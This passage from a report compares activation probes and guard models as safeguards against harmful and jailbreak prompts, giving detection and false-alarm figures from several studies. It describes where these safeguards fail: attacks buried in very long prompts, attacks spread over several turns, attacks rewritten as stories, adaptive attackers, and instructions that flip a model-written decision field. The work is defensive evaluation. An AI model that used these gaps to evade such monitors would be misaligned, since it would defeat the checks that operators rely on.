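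| Legitimate security requests flagged | 14.09% | 6.71% | 11.41% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% | 13.69% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 6.06% | 3.03% | 99.13% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 13.51% | 26.25% | 63.32% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.74% | 2.41% | 70.48% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 20.65% | 42.46% | 47.56% |

The selected probe is competitive with Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It was better on long prompts and known jailbreaks, and it flagged fewer legitimate security requests. Anthropic's probe raised extra false alarms on harmless science, but Google's result suggests that probes can avoid such errors near sensitive topics. Google trained its probe on legitimate security requests, which may explain the difference.

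The simple probe failed on long prompts because it averages the scores of all tokens. These prompts were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. If 50 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt reveal the attack, they make up one eighteen-thousandth of the average and barely change it. The selected probe instead uses the highest-scoring ten-token window, and surrounding harmless text doesn't lower that score. But a longer prompt contains more windows that can look harmful by accident, and the selected probe flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the simple probe.

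Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but Kramár and colleagues found that it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The selected probe still had trouble with attacks that unfold over several turns or that a model has rewritten as stories. The team says its techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

In Google's cascade, the probe alone decides when its score is very high or very low, and the system calls Flash only for scores in between. This saves a call on obvious attacks, but a false alarm with a very high score leads straight to a refusal, whereas Anthropic's system always runs a second check before refusing.

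Kramár and colleagues report that consulting Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, and that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. They warn that the margins of error are wide and mostly overlap. They also weight false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as misses in that overall error, so an operator with other priorities might rank the systems differently.

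### Probes and guard models on the same prompts

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compares a probe with a guard model on the same prompts. Llorente-Saguer fitted the probe with only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then set each classifier to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

| Classifier | Harmful prompts caught | Time per prompt |
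|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 99.6% | 50 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 93.2% | 74 ms |
| Probe, average over 12 models | 79.7% | 4 ms |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 30.4% | 90 ms |

The probe was much faster but clearly less accurate than the two best guard models. The 4-millisecond figure applies when the answering model is processing the prompt anyway. If it has to process the prompt just for the probe, the total is 26 milliseconds. In the merged designs, a single decision token takes about 20 milliseconds at the speed assumed earlier.

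The times aren't strictly comparable, because the guard models ran on a faster graphics card and the probe's 26 milliseconds was measured on small models, with at most 1.3 billion parameters. A guard model can also run in parallel with the start of the answer, so its 50 to 90 milliseconds need not delay the first word.

Accuracy depends on where the probe reads the activations. On the four instruction-tuned models in this test, Llorente-Saguer's main method caught 81.3% of harmful prompts. Reading the activations at the last token of the prompt, after applying the standard chat template, raised this to 90.8%. That is close to Llama Guard 3's result, although the comparison covers only four small models.

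Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, tested a slightly more complex probe on adversarial prompts. It classified 96.7% of all prompts correctly, cut harmful responses by more than half and did substantially better than Llama Guard 3 on adversarial prompts. Llorente-Saguer used only plainly worded prompts, so the two studies don't contradict each other. A guard model may be the better choice for plainly worded requests but not for those that attackers have disguised.

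SingProbe reports results close to those of the best guard models. Its better probe had an average F1 of 0.867 on requests, compared with 0.871 for the best guard model, and 0.873 on responses, compared with 0.860. But SingProbe classifies a request by letting the model write up to 512 tokens of its answer and averaging the probe's scores over that text. This is a fair test of a monitor that runs while the model answers, but it doesn't show how well the probe could stop a request before the answer begins.

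*PGuard* (2026) reports a higher F1 for another probe than for a separate guard on a set of jailbreaks, 95.2 against 92.9 out of 100. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 62 harmful items, of which each caught 59. If so, the entire difference comes from false alarms, 3 for the probe and 6 for the separate guard. On ordinary responses, where false alarms matter more, the probe did worse, blocking 0.215% against the separate guard's 0.144%.

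### Whether a probe is a second opinion

A probe relies on the answering model's internal activations, so the earlier objection to a shared context also applies to it. In the SAGE experiments, disguising requests shifted the models' internal states, and such a shift could also mislead a probe.

But the probe doesn't depend on the model's decision to refuse. Llorente-Saguer also tested versions of the models that other people had altered to remove the tendency to refuse. The probes separated harmful from harmless prompts almost equally well in these versions, with AUROC changing by no more than 0.003. This makes probes a natural remedy for the discrimination-generation gap, although the altered models weren't tested on disguised requests.

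A probe also has an advantage over a decision field, because the model doesn't write the verdict. An instruction in the user's text can get a model to write "answer" in a decision field, but to lower a probe's score, an attacker has to find wording that changes the activations in the right way, normally without seeing the score. Anthropic's external classifier adds a different model that reads the text, which is probably the safer protection against requests that mislead the answering model.

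### Access to activations and changes of model

An operator can add a probe only if it can read the model's activations. Anthropic and Google can do this with their own models, and so can anyone who runs an open model. The bank in the cost example calls Opus 5.5 through an ordinary API that returns only text, so it would have to rely on the provider's probe, which would enforce the provider's policy on weapons rather than the bank's rule on forged payslips.

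In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen argues for separate filters because they work in front of any model, including several at once, and can stop a request before the answering model starts to process it. A probe works only after the answering model has processed the request, so the operator pays for that input even on refusals, as in the merged designs.

*ProbGuard* (2026) proposes estimating risk from the probabilities of a model's output tokens instead of its activations. Like the MULI detector, this needs less access to the model than a probe does, but the provider still has to reveal the probabilities.

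A probe's weights are also specific to one model. Llorente-Saguer fitted probes on base models, then applied the same weights to the instruction-tuned versions. The probes lost little performance in three of the four model families. In the fourth, Gemma 3, the transferred probe caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 75.1% for a probe fitted on the instruction-tuned version. AUROC fell only from 0.979 to 0.922, so an operator who checked only AUROC could easily miss the problem.

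When the answering model changes, the operator needs a new probe and a new threshold, and the old test results no longer show how well the gate works. Refitting the probe takes little work if a few hundred examples are enough, and SingProbe's developers have already adapted it to 29 open models. Testing the refitted probe takes far more work. Anthropic's testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system, whose probe reads the activations of Sonnet 4.5. A separate classifier can stay the same when the answering model changes, so more of its earlier testing remains useful.
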